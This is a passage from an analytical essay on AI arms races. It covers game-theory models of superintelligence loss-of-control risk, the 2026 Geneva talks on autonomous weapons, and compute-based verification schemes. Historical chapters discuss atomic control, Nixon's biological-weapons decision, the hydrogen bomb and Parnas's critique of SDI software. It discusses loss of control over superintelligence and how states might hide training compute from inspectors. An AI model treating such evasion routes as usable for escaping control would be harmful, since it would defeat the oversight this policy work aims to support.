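| 0% | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 5% | C above 2.7 | C above 13.8 |
| 10% | C above 6.0 | C above 28.6 |

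Two states would keep to a pause that cut the risk of losing control from 15 to 10 per cent only if they thought that outcome extremely bad. Both would benefit from the lower risk, but each would be almost as tempted to get ahead as before.

If Yampolskiy is right, no pause could make superintelligence safe, and the only good outcome would be for nobody to build it. Suppose a state values the present situation at 0.5, halfway between defeat and victory. A state that broke a permanent ban would be the only one racing, so it would be certain to build superintelligence first. If racing carries a 15 per cent risk, the ban is stable once C exceeds about 2.3, which is not much harder to reach than 1.6. But a state never gains by abstaining alone, because one racer creates the same 15 per cent risk as two. Even if racing were certain to end in loss of control, a state that abstained while its rival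 raced would be no better off than if it had raced too.

The upper threshold in the original model depends on the assumption that a state that has paused still beats a racing rival 18 per cent of the time, and that its win averts the catastrophe. The other three models do not share this assumption. In Abraham and colleagues' model, the careful country may come first but still suffers the shared harm because its rival accelerated. The LessWrong post gives a state that pauses no chance of winning, and Katzke and Futerman assign the lowest payoff to holding back alone. In all three, a country that expects its rival to race has no reason to hold back by itself. The finding that fear can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust game is therefore much more robust than the finding that fear can make a country stop by itself.

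### Whose disaster it would be

Fear can change the game in this way only if a loss of control would hurt both sides. If a government expected the harm to fall entirely on its rival, its C would be 0 and it would race as it would for any other weapon. Abraham and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, since one country may be better than another at passing the risks on to others. Stanley Baldwin's bomber was an extreme case. He thought nobody could stop it, but it destroyed the other side's cities, so Britain had a reason to have as many bombers as its neighbours.

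If a disaster would strike only the country responsible, that country would have good reason to be careful. But its rival would have no safety reason to ask it to stop, and might be pleased to see it fail. The two countries would have no shared danger on which to base an agreement.

Most failures of military AI are local in this sense. A drone swarm that attacks the wrong people harms those nearby but usually endangers neither the government that sent it nor its rival. When Pete Hegseth accepted "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, he could reasonably assume that errors by such weapons would not destroy the United States. That assumption fails for superintelligence if the warnings are right. A government that treated superintelligence like drones would then be ignoring the one danger that could make racing irrational.

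## The claim that no agreement could hold

A government that fears an uncontrolled superintelligence needs its rivals to stop too, but many advocates of racing answer that no agreement to stop could last. Their argument, which also comes up in debates about autonomous weapons, goes like this:

1. AI is software, and nobody can count programs the way satellites count missile silos.
2. A government could therefore break a limit without getting caught.
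3. One cheat would gain a decisive advantage.

Therefore limits bind only the honest, and no prudent government should accept them.

The claim is about controlling the competition rather than the machines. The premise that AI cannot be counted is true of programs, which anyone can copy in minutes, but less true of what the programs need. The code that lets a small drone choose its target fits on a cheap computer, but an army with a secret copy would gain little without thousands of drones and people trained to use them. A project that might produce superintelligence could be decisive, but at present it needs enormous data centres. The argument is strong only for something that is both easy to hide and decisive, and much of the dispute is over whether AI will become both.

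### Inspection and ownership in 1946

American officials faced a similar argument about the atomic bomb. In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee on international control, chaired by his deputy, Dean Acheson. Five consultants did most of the committee's work, including David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan that March.

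The consultants had started by looking for an inspection system that would provide security, but they gave up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that if nations kept atomic energy in their own hands, the facts "preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" for a ban on atomic weapons. The same mines and plants could supply power stations or bombs, so an inspector would have to spot a small diversion from lawful work or guess what the owner meant to do later. The consultants also thought it "unrealistic" to rely on a simple promise not to use the bomb.

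This impossibility claim was conditional. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* blamed "the element of rivalry between nations" for making inspection alone unworkable. It proposed to remove the rivalry by having an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, while nations kept the harmless work. Inspection would then be much easier, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. On these terms, the report found the problem "both hopeful and manageable".

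The plan's obvious weakness was that the authority's plants would have to stand in some country, whose government could seize them. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed spreading the plants among nations, so that a seizure would give the others warning and leave them with plants of their own. This would give them time to react, but it would not guarantee their safety. The report also acknowledged that international control would end the United States' monopoly sooner, though it said the monopoly would "inevitably disappear" anyway.

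### The Baruch Plan and the uses of its failure

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's Atomic Energy Commission that violators must face certain punishment and that no great power should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that governments first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then work out the controls. At the end of December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not go further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

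Each side proposed an order of steps that protected itself. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. Stalin had made the bomb an urgent priority in August 1945, and he might have rejected any plan. So the failure to agree is good evidence that neither government would go first, but it is little evidence about whether international ownership would have worked, because nobody tried it.

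Both governments still made use of the failure. Soviet diplomats described the plan as a scheme to keep the American monopoly. Truman announced in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control, which made the lack of an agreement a standing reason to build. That April, Paul Nitze led the drafting of NSC-68, the policy paper that called for a great expansion of American arms. NSC-68 accepted that a control system could give notice of a violation, but held that negotiating one would be impossible until Soviet policy had changed drastically.

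The consultants had argued that inspection would fail between rivals, so the dangerous plants should have a common owner. After 1946, Washington kept the belief that inspection would fail but dropped the proposal for common ownership, and what had been an argument for an unusually ambitious agreement was now used against having any agreement.

Later experience also partly counts against the first half. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries keep their nuclear plants in national hands and accept inspectors, roughly the arrangement the consultants had rejected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have the bomb by 1975. Nine have it today. Inspectors did miss a large secret programme in Iraq before the war of 1991, and North Korea left the treaty and built bombs. American alliances probably did as much as inspection to keep the number down. Inspection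 under the treaty also doesn't have to be as reliable as the consultants required, because how reliable it must be depends on how much damage one undetected violation can do. A few hidden bombs could be decisive in a world where nobody is supposed to have any, but they matter much less when several countries already have hundreds.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with five protocols that each set rules for one kind of weapon. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks, warned in Al-Monitor (2026) that if governments waited, "it almost gets to a stage where you're too late". The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

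A treaty has wide support. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a ban, had counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument. Only about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia, according to a statement by the campaign's director in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and a further resolution in October 2026 won 163 votes. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than joining a treaty does, so fewer governments would accept binding limits on their own arsenals than these totals suggest.

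In early September the expert group had agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument. Diplomats said the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Washington formally asked at least six countries to back its position. *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (NV, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the two delegations removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the text.

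The review conference opened on 16 November to decide what should come next. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States then proposed spending five years on optional guidelines, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting, but it appeared in a pro-treaty group's newsletter, and some of its reporting on the closed sessions is second-hand. The mandate began with two proposals Løvold had described in October, in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* and *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

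| Stage | What the expert group would do |
|---|---|
| Seven countries' proposal, October | Negotiate a protocol during 2027, over 25 days |
| Committee chair's draft, 23 October | Negotiate a protocol by 2028, over 30 days |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Consider and formulate" becomes an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
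| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly refused to accept either the word "negotiate" or the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. According to Jurist, the parties put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework until the draft is finished. They will then need consensus again, so the United States or Russia can still keep it from becoming law. Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it.

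The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The new mandate goes further than the previous one, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda quoted by the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group now has to produce the instrument itself. But after twelve years of talks, a mandate to write a text of unknown status is little progress.

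### Impossible, unnecessary or undesirable

The American and Russian objections were not claims that a treaty would be impossible to keep.

| Objection to a treaty | Who made it | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, because the law of war already covers these weapons | The United States and Russia | Cases that existing law leaves unclear |
| Undesirable, because binding rules are the wrong approach | The United States | Showing that the benefits outweigh the lost freedom of action |
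| Impossible, because rivals would cheat undetected | Neither, in the arguments reported from Geneva | Workable verification |

American officials under both parties have preferred voluntary rules. Under President Biden, the State Department's Josh Dorosin told a meeting in Geneva that Washington wanted "the development of a non-binding code of conduct", according to Truthout's *Biden administration rejects calls for ban on killer robots*. The Trump administration has used stronger language. In 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI because it saw the resolution as the start of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The United States had voted for a similar resolution a year earlier.

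Russia spoke more about procedure. At a preparatory meeting, its delegate demanded that the work proceed in a "non-politicized manner" and complained about observers who accused states, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). Russia also argued that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons.

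The argument from existing law has some merit, since no new treaty is needed to condemn the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, for example. But general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed when governments wrote a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995, and the argument would have counted against that protocol too. Existing law also differs between states, so a government that says it is enough should be able to specify which law it means. Turkey, which shares the United States' preference for guidelines, reminded the expert group in September that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a main source of the modern rules on targeting. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate insists that the word "must" in the group's text applies to each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

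Turkey also wanted it on record that nothing in the text required anyone to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". Most ways of checking a weapon's software would need some such access. If governments refuse it, their own choice will have made verification impossible.

Officials may believe that rivals would cheat but prefer not to say so in front of them. Still, if their stated reasons are their real ones, even perfect verification would not change their votes, and campaigners who try to prove that a treaty could be enforced are answering an objection nobody has raised in Geneva. The impossibility claim is more common among strategists who argue for building first. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, who wants binding rules, shares one of its premises. She told NPR that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or make, even for criminal groups, and meant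 this as a reason to adopt rules quickly.

### Agreements with weak verification

Governments have kept agreements that they could not fully check. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year a complete ban on nuclear tests would need; Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. In 1963 they and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left out underground tests. The treaty provides for no inspectors, and none of the three resumed testing in the atmosphere.

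Sceptics reply that the superpowers moved their tests underground and kept improving their bombs. They can add that the protocol on blinding lasers, which also has no inspectors, forbids a weapon that few armies badly wanted. When a secret programme looked more valuable, the Soviet Union broke the 1972 treaty on biological weapons on a large scale. Sceptics can fairly conclude that states keep unverified promises mainly when breaking them would gain little or would be hard to hide. But that still leaves room for many useful treaties, and the 1963 negotiators reached one by leaving out the ban on underground tests, which they could not verify.

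The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is better evidence for the sceptics, and it involves no secret cheating. Its supporters negotiated it outside the CCW, where the need for consensus had obstructed them, and Løvold expects supporters of rules on autonomous weapons to look outside the CCW too. The great military powers did not join. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving, because Russia had never joined and they feared a Russian attack. More inspectors would not have kept them in, since everyone knew that Russia had mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia or the United States could come under the same strain. But those countries had kept to the mine treaty for years before the threat grew, and they left openly, so their neighbours knew their position.

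An inspector of autonomous weapons would also face the problem that the owner can change a drone's software an hour after the inspector leaves. A single setting may determine whether the drone needs its pilot's approval before attacking. The experts' September text helps a little, because the chair recorded that its description of an autonomous weapon rests on what a system "is capable of", not on the purpose it was designed for. The consultants of 1946 had the same idea when they wanted to make an unauthorised mine illegal in itself, since a capability is easier to check than an intention. But such a rule might cover a great many drones that people mostly fly by hand.

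The alternative is to regulate use. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Investigators can look for violations of such a rule by examining wreckage after an attack, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. A sceptic would answer that accounts of that attack still differ on how much the software decided, and that the investigation came too late for the victims. Baldwin's objection that the weapons still exist also applies to such a rule.

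### Counting chips instead of programs

For the most powerful AI systems, proposals for verification concentrate on computing hardware. Training them takes many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described how a government might show that it had not broken a limit on training:

1. Authorities track the chips from the factory, so that they know who owns them and where they are.
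2. The chips keep occasional records of the model that they are training.
3. The owner gives inspectors an account of each training run.
4. Inspectors take records from a random sample of chips and check that the declared runs could have produced them.

Inspectors can use sampling to detect violations without examining everything. Suppose that 2 per cent of the chips in a data centre are secretly being used for a forbidden project. If inspectors examine 200 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the misused chips is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. They must still be able to recognise the violation, and the owner must not be able to forge the records.

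Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, examined several possible agreements and how states might check each other's compliance. They are fairly optimistic about verifying large-scale AI development, though much of the necessary research remains to be done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent methods, so that a state that evades one may still be caught by another. One method relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues warn that developers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, so this kind of verification is possible but not yet available.

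Sceptics have several answers. The simplest is that a government could hide a data centre, since sampling works only on chips that the owner has declared. A site with 100,000 high-end chips is hard to hide, because it uses around 150 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 100,000 homes, and needs cooling to match. A few hundred chips in a warehouse are much easier to hide, and a determined government could link many such sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) therefore proposes rules that cover clusters with as little computing power as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That might work, but it would mean monitoring a very large number of ordinary businesses and universities.

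A more serious objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. A computing limit that is safe this year may be too high in five years, and each reduction makes a forbidden project easier to hide. Scher and colleagues concede that advances in AI could weaken their scheme, and they propose restrictions on research as well. Research is largely people thinking and writing code, so it is much harder to inspect than a data centre. If this progress continues, the premise that AI cannot be counted will become more accurate, and a treaty on computing will work best if governments agree to it soon.

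Inspection can also reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often shows a rival where to strike. An inspector inside a military data centre might learn what the models are for and how to sabotage them. Designers of AI verification try to avoid this with devices that report only whether a rule has been kept. Each side would then have to trust a device that the other might have tampered with, so the two would probably have to build and test it together.

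Common ownership of the largest data centres, along the lines of the 1946 plan, would avoid some of these problems. It would also revive the dispute between Baruch and Gromyko, because the country with the most computing power would have to hand it over before it could be sure that nobody else was hiding any.

### Raising the price of cheating

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if others find out, which happens with probability p. Cheating leaves the government better off on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so a detection rate above G/(G + L) is enough to deter it. If L is four times G, that threshold is 20 per cent.

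A norm raises both L and p, even without inspectors. Once most governments regard a weapon as illegitimate, suppliers hesitate to sell parts for it, engineers are more likely to refuse the work or leak it, and allies have a reason to impose sanctions. An army that hides the weapon also cannot easily train with it or export it.

Sceptics answer that L is only a threatened penalty, and that governments often decline to impose such penalties on a powerful country. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for this reason. Sceptics also point out that engineers leak more readily in a democracy than in a police state, so a norm may most constrain the societies that were least likely to cheat. Both objections are reasonable, and better sensors would not resolve either of them.

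Cheating is harder to deter when it could bring a decisive advantage. If the gain from success is 99 times the loss from exposure, the detection rate has to exceed 99 per cent to deter cheating, and no inspectorate can promise that. The gain from drones is far smaller, but the gain from superintelligence may be that large, at least to a government that expects to control the result. Detection can still work there if it comes early enough to stop the project, because the cheat then gains nothing. A secret project that runs a 10 per cent risk of exposure each year has about a 41 per cent chance of being found within five years, but only a 10 per cent chance if it needs just one year. Inspectors therefore have to consider how long cheating takes as well as how easy it is to hide, and faster AI development gives them less time to find it.

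## When uncontrollability was the reason to hold back

Governments have sometimes given up a weapon without inspectors and without waiting for their rivals. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because nobody could be sure of controlling them. Scientists had made a related argument against the hydrogen bomb twenty years earlier and lost. A software engineer made another related argument against President Reagan's missile shield in 1985, with a less clear result.

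### Nixon and biological weapons

In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (25 November 1969), Nixon said that biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced all lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, limited research to defence, and asked the Pentagon how to dispose of its stocks. His reasoning is close to the general case for restraint, because an epidemic could reach the country that started it. But he called the consequences only "potentially" uncontrollable, which is a much weaker claim than saying that control is impossible.

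Nixon's officials had spent six months reviewing the subject, and their papers are now mostly declassified. The National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable" and "relatively unreliable", and concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Commanders could neither predict nor confine the effects, and in an all-out nuclear war the agents would probably be redundant. Retaliation would also be slow, because the United States would have to detect an attack, deliver its own agents, and wait for people to fall ill.

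The staff thus treated the lack of control as one cause of the low military value, because an officer who cannot predict where a disease will stop cannot plan an operation around it. The two reasons for holding back therefore cannot be separated.

The American nuclear arsenal mattered at least as much. At a meeting on 30 October, recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Henry Kissinger asked why the country would need biological weapons if it was using nuclear ones. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy, representing the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that it depended on how much destruction was desirable, and gave Western Europe as an example. Kissinger asked how anyone could be sure that an epidemic there would not spread to Eastern Europe. Vannoy said it was possible to prepare the population. His better argument was that a strict treaty on nuclear arms might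 one day remove the substitute for biological weapons, leaving the United States with nothing to match a Soviet biological arsenal.

Some officials doubted that the weapons were so hard to control. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), the main report of the review, lists uncertain control first among the arguments against keeping lethal agents. But a footnote adds that tests had shown the agents could be controlled with large safety zones, except in a strategic attack. The reviewer in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology) calls the danger of global plagues a "red herring", because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Anthrax spores can drift a long way on the wind, but their victims do not start an epidemic. Nixon's most frightening reason therefore hardly applied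 to the weapons he was giving up, although it did apply to weapons that somebody might develop.

He was not giving up much. The programme cost $36.4 million a year, compared with a proposed $172 million for chemical warfare. The armed forces had eight aircraft spray devices for biological agents and no missiles ready to carry them.

On the same day that Nixon renounced biological weapons, he promised never to use lethal or incapacitating chemical weapons first, but kept a stockpile for retaliation. Nerve gas works within minutes and mostly stays near where it lands, so an army can use it on a battlefield. Officials also believed that Soviet chemical forces in Europe were stronger than NATO's. Nuclear weapons were available as a substitute for both chemical and biological weapons, so their availability cannot fully explain why he gave up only the latter. Biological weapons were slow and hard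 to control, which counted against them, but one comparison cannot separate the effect of those defects from that of the weaker evidence of a Soviet biological threat.

Nixon also had political reasons to end the program. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes growing public criticism, sharpened by the Vietnam War, and a president keen to take credit as a peacemaker. The United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so it also had a selfish interest in discouraging weapons that would make mass killing cheap. The political-military group warned that any state with even a limited modern industry could acquire a crude biological or chemical arsenal. The reviewer in *Issues in Science and Technology* finds fear of a "poor man's atomic bomb" a plausible motive.

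### The treaty and the programme that broke it

Nixon's officials had all the premises that are usually used to argue for unilateral deployment. The intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union had everything it needed to develop biological weapons. The CIA's representative at the October meeting had no information about Soviet plans, and Vannoy said that without on-site inspection the United States had "zero capability" of detecting production. Nixon gave up the weapons anyway and backed a British draft treaty that did not provide for routine inspections.

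This was reasonable if the weapons were nearly useless to the United States. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group pointed out that if the country limited itself to research, a treaty would put it in no more danger, because a rival that cheated would have gained the same advantage without a treaty. The report also included the counterargument that accepting one unverifiable treaty would make it harder to refuse others. Kissinger thought that the low priority of biological weapons was itself "a form of tacit arms control", because attention from senior officials tends to raise a programme's priority.

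The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, yet it expanded its secret weapons programme as the treaty was taking effect. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible.

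The Soviet scientists also worked on smallpox and plague, which do spread from person to person. Uncontrollability was therefore a much stronger argument against the Soviet arsenal than against the American one, but only the Americans accepted it.

One reason may be that Soviet leaders did not believe Nixon. According to Wampler, they had grounds for suspicion. American defensive research left room for offensive work, and a congressional inquiry in 1975 found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of Nixon's order. The stock was too small to fight a war with, but neither country could inspect the other's facilities, including Fort Detrick, the main American laboratory, and Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union.

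The Soviet violation shows that the treaty could not ensure compliance, but not that Nixon chose badly. The United States still had its nuclear deterrent, and a secret Soviet arsenal would not have made American anthrax more useful.

### The hydrogen bomb

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, urged Kissinger in October 1969 to end the biological weapons programme. Twenty years earlier, he had signed a recommendation against the hydrogen bomb.

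After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to respond by developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, and there is a practical limit to how much material it can use. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite a second fuel, and designers can add more of that fuel to make a bigger explosion. According to a 1949 memorandum from the Commission to President Truman (*Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), one such bomb could obliterate 100 square miles or more.

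Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write the 1946 plan for international control, chaired the advisers. Oppenheimer (1949), in *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, told the commission that once the ignition problem was solved, "there is no limit to the explosive power of the bomb itself" except the difficulty of delivering it. All eight advisers present opposed developing the bomb. Six of them, including DuBridge, argued that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi went further in a separate statement, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

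The scientists meant that nobody could confine the bomb's effects to a military target and that no natural limit would stop governments from building larger ones. They did not dispute that a president could decide whether to use it or that its designers could choose its size. Their claim was about limits on destruction, which overlaps only partly with the question of human control. Lewis Strauss, a commission member who favoured the bomb, saw a weakness in this claim. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he agreed that the weapon would be destructive on an unprecedented scale but pointed out that people had said the same of the atomic bomb. Anyone who accepted the atomic bomb therefore needed another reason to reject a larger one.

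The advisers gave the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, and Oppenheimer later testified that feasibility had not been the reason for their recommendation. The majority statement of the General Advisory Committee (1949) argued that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from building their own, and that if the Russians used one, the United States could reply about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to proceed. They thought the pledge would not need inspectors because the United States could probably detect a rival's test from a distance.

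In a meeting of a few minutes on 31 January 1950, Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he decided to go ahead. Truman's public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said only that the commission would "continue its work", but The New York Review of Books reports that he secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

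The answer to Truman's question does not settle what to do, because the scientists had never denied that the Soviets might succeed, only that it would matter much if they were first. The deciding premise was that being second would be intolerable, a word the Joint Chiefs had used in their advice to Truman. Edward Teller, the physicist who campaigned hardest for the bomb, had also claimed as early as 1945 that control was impossible. He wrote to Fermi that if the bomb could be developed, "it is out of our powers to prevent it", which implied that restraint would only delay it.

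The events of those months made it hard for Truman to accept being second. Communists had won the civil war in China, and a few days before the meeting he learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project, had confessed to spying for Moscow. According to an article from Oxford University Press, the Communists seemed to be overtaking the United States on every front. Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into the decision, but according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, he had little doubt about what he would decide. So the answer to the one question he is said to have asked may have confirmed his choice more than determined it.

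Truman was right about the Soviet Union. Its physicists were already working on a hydrogen bomb. They tested a partly thermonuclear device in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), by Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considers whether waiting would have been dangerous. York argued that the advisers had been basically correct, because the United States already had many atomic bombs, would soon have some very large ones, and could have quickly followed a Soviet test with a hydrogen bomb of its own. Unlike Truman, York knew about both countries' tests. But the advisers had made the same point about the atomic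 stockpile in 1949, when Truman could have weighed it.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was a research programme for a shield that would destroy Soviet missiles in flight, partly from space. Computers would have to detect the launches, tell warheads from decoys, assign targets to weapons and check which shots had missed. The best time to hit a missile is during the few minutes when its engines are burning, so people could do little more than switch the system on.

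David Parnas, a leading software engineer, joined a panel advising the programme on computing and resigned from it in June 1985. His background made him an awkward opponent for the Pentagon. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle software for a Navy bomber, still consulted for the Navy and did not object to weapons in general. He told the newspaper that scientists had a duty to reply that "we have no technological magic" to do what Reagan asked.

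Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave his reasons in a set of short essays that he had sent in with his resignation. He started from a difference between software and most other engineering. If a bridge holds ten tonnes and then twenty, it will almost certainly hold fifteen, so engineers can test a few loads and infer the rest. A program has an enormous number of possible states, and one wrong instruction can make it fail in a single state while it works in all the neighbouring ones. Programmers therefore depend on heavy use to uncover mistakes, and large programs hardly ever work properly the first time. Parnas argued that the missile shield would lack everything that normally makes up for this:

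- Nobody could test it realistically. That would take a full-scale nuclear attack, with the explosions, jamming and damage that come with one.
- Its designers could not know the conditions in which it would work. The enemy would choose the missiles, the decoys and the timing, and would try to destroy some of the computers and communication links on which the rest depended.
- There would be no time for repairs. Programmers normally correct software after it fails in service, but this system's entire period of service might last half an hour or a little more.

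A program with a 1 per cent chance of failing in each battle would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 realistic trials without a failure. Even 300 successes would therefore leave some doubt, and the shield would not have had a single realistic trial before it was used in war.

Bowyer (2002), in a teaching module on the dispute, describes Parnas as holding that adequate software was impossible in principle. Parnas argued that although the program might happen to work, nobody could have good grounds for believing so beforehand, and that a president who could not trust the shield could not safely give up nuclear missiles. He later added that the Soviet Union would have to plan for the possibility that the shield worked, and would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The United States would then be in an arms race without protection it could count on.

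The programme's officials told The New York Times that they could test the system by simulation. Simulations find many mistakes, but a simulated enemy uses only the tricks its designers have thought of.

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist and a founder of artificial intelligence, disputed the impossibility claim. In *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that no law of computer science prevents people from proving mathematically that even the most complex programs meet their specifications. In a letter that July, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against the programme. He was right that no such law exists. But if the specification describes the wrong decoys, a program proven to meet it will still shoot at the wrong objects. McCarthy's reply therefore addresses programming errors but does not answer Parnas's point about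 unknown conditions.

The panel that Parnas had left, by then called the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. Its members, from industry, government and universities, thought the software was feasible if the Pentagon stopped treating it as something to add once the weapons were designed. They wanted engineers to develop battle management and the overall architecture together, and to make the programming easier by using many loosely connected battle stations instead of one central command. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made the same case to a political audience. If each station runs its own software, a mistake in one need not bring down the rest, and engineers can test a few stations and draw conclusions about the whole.

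Parnas answered that the stations could not be so independent. They would need one another's data to track warheads and pick out decoys, and each would still need a large and complicated program. They would also affect one another through their shared targets, even if they never exchanged a message. Stations with copies of the same program would share its mistakes. Decentralisation protects against some failures, especially physical damage, but we can infer how hundreds of stations would behave from a few only if the stations barely interact.

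The two sides were also answering different questions. Writing as members of the Eastport group, Cohen and Seitz said in *Star Wars Software* that the group's report dealt only with technical and management matters, and that its task was not to propose national policy. A panel that asks whether engineers can build a useful defence may well conclude that they can. Parnas was asking whether a country could stake its survival on that defence, as Reagan's speech implied it could.

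By the late 1980s officials had lowered their aim to a first stage that would stop some of the warheads and make a Soviet attack harder to plan. This weakened Parnas's objection, because a partial defence can tolerate failures that a complete one cannot. Baldwin had made a similar retreat over the bomber in 1934. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected the programme towards defence against small attacks, and in 1993 the Clinton administration closed it. By then it had spent about $30 billion without bringing any space-based weapon into service.

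Parnas doesn't deserve credit for this result, because the lasers were far from ready, the cost was enormous, and the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Nobody tried to write the complete battle software, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The United States later fielded a small ground-based system meant to stop a handful of missiles, and in 2025 President Trump revived the plan for interceptors in space as part of a shield called Golden Dome.

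### Why the results differed

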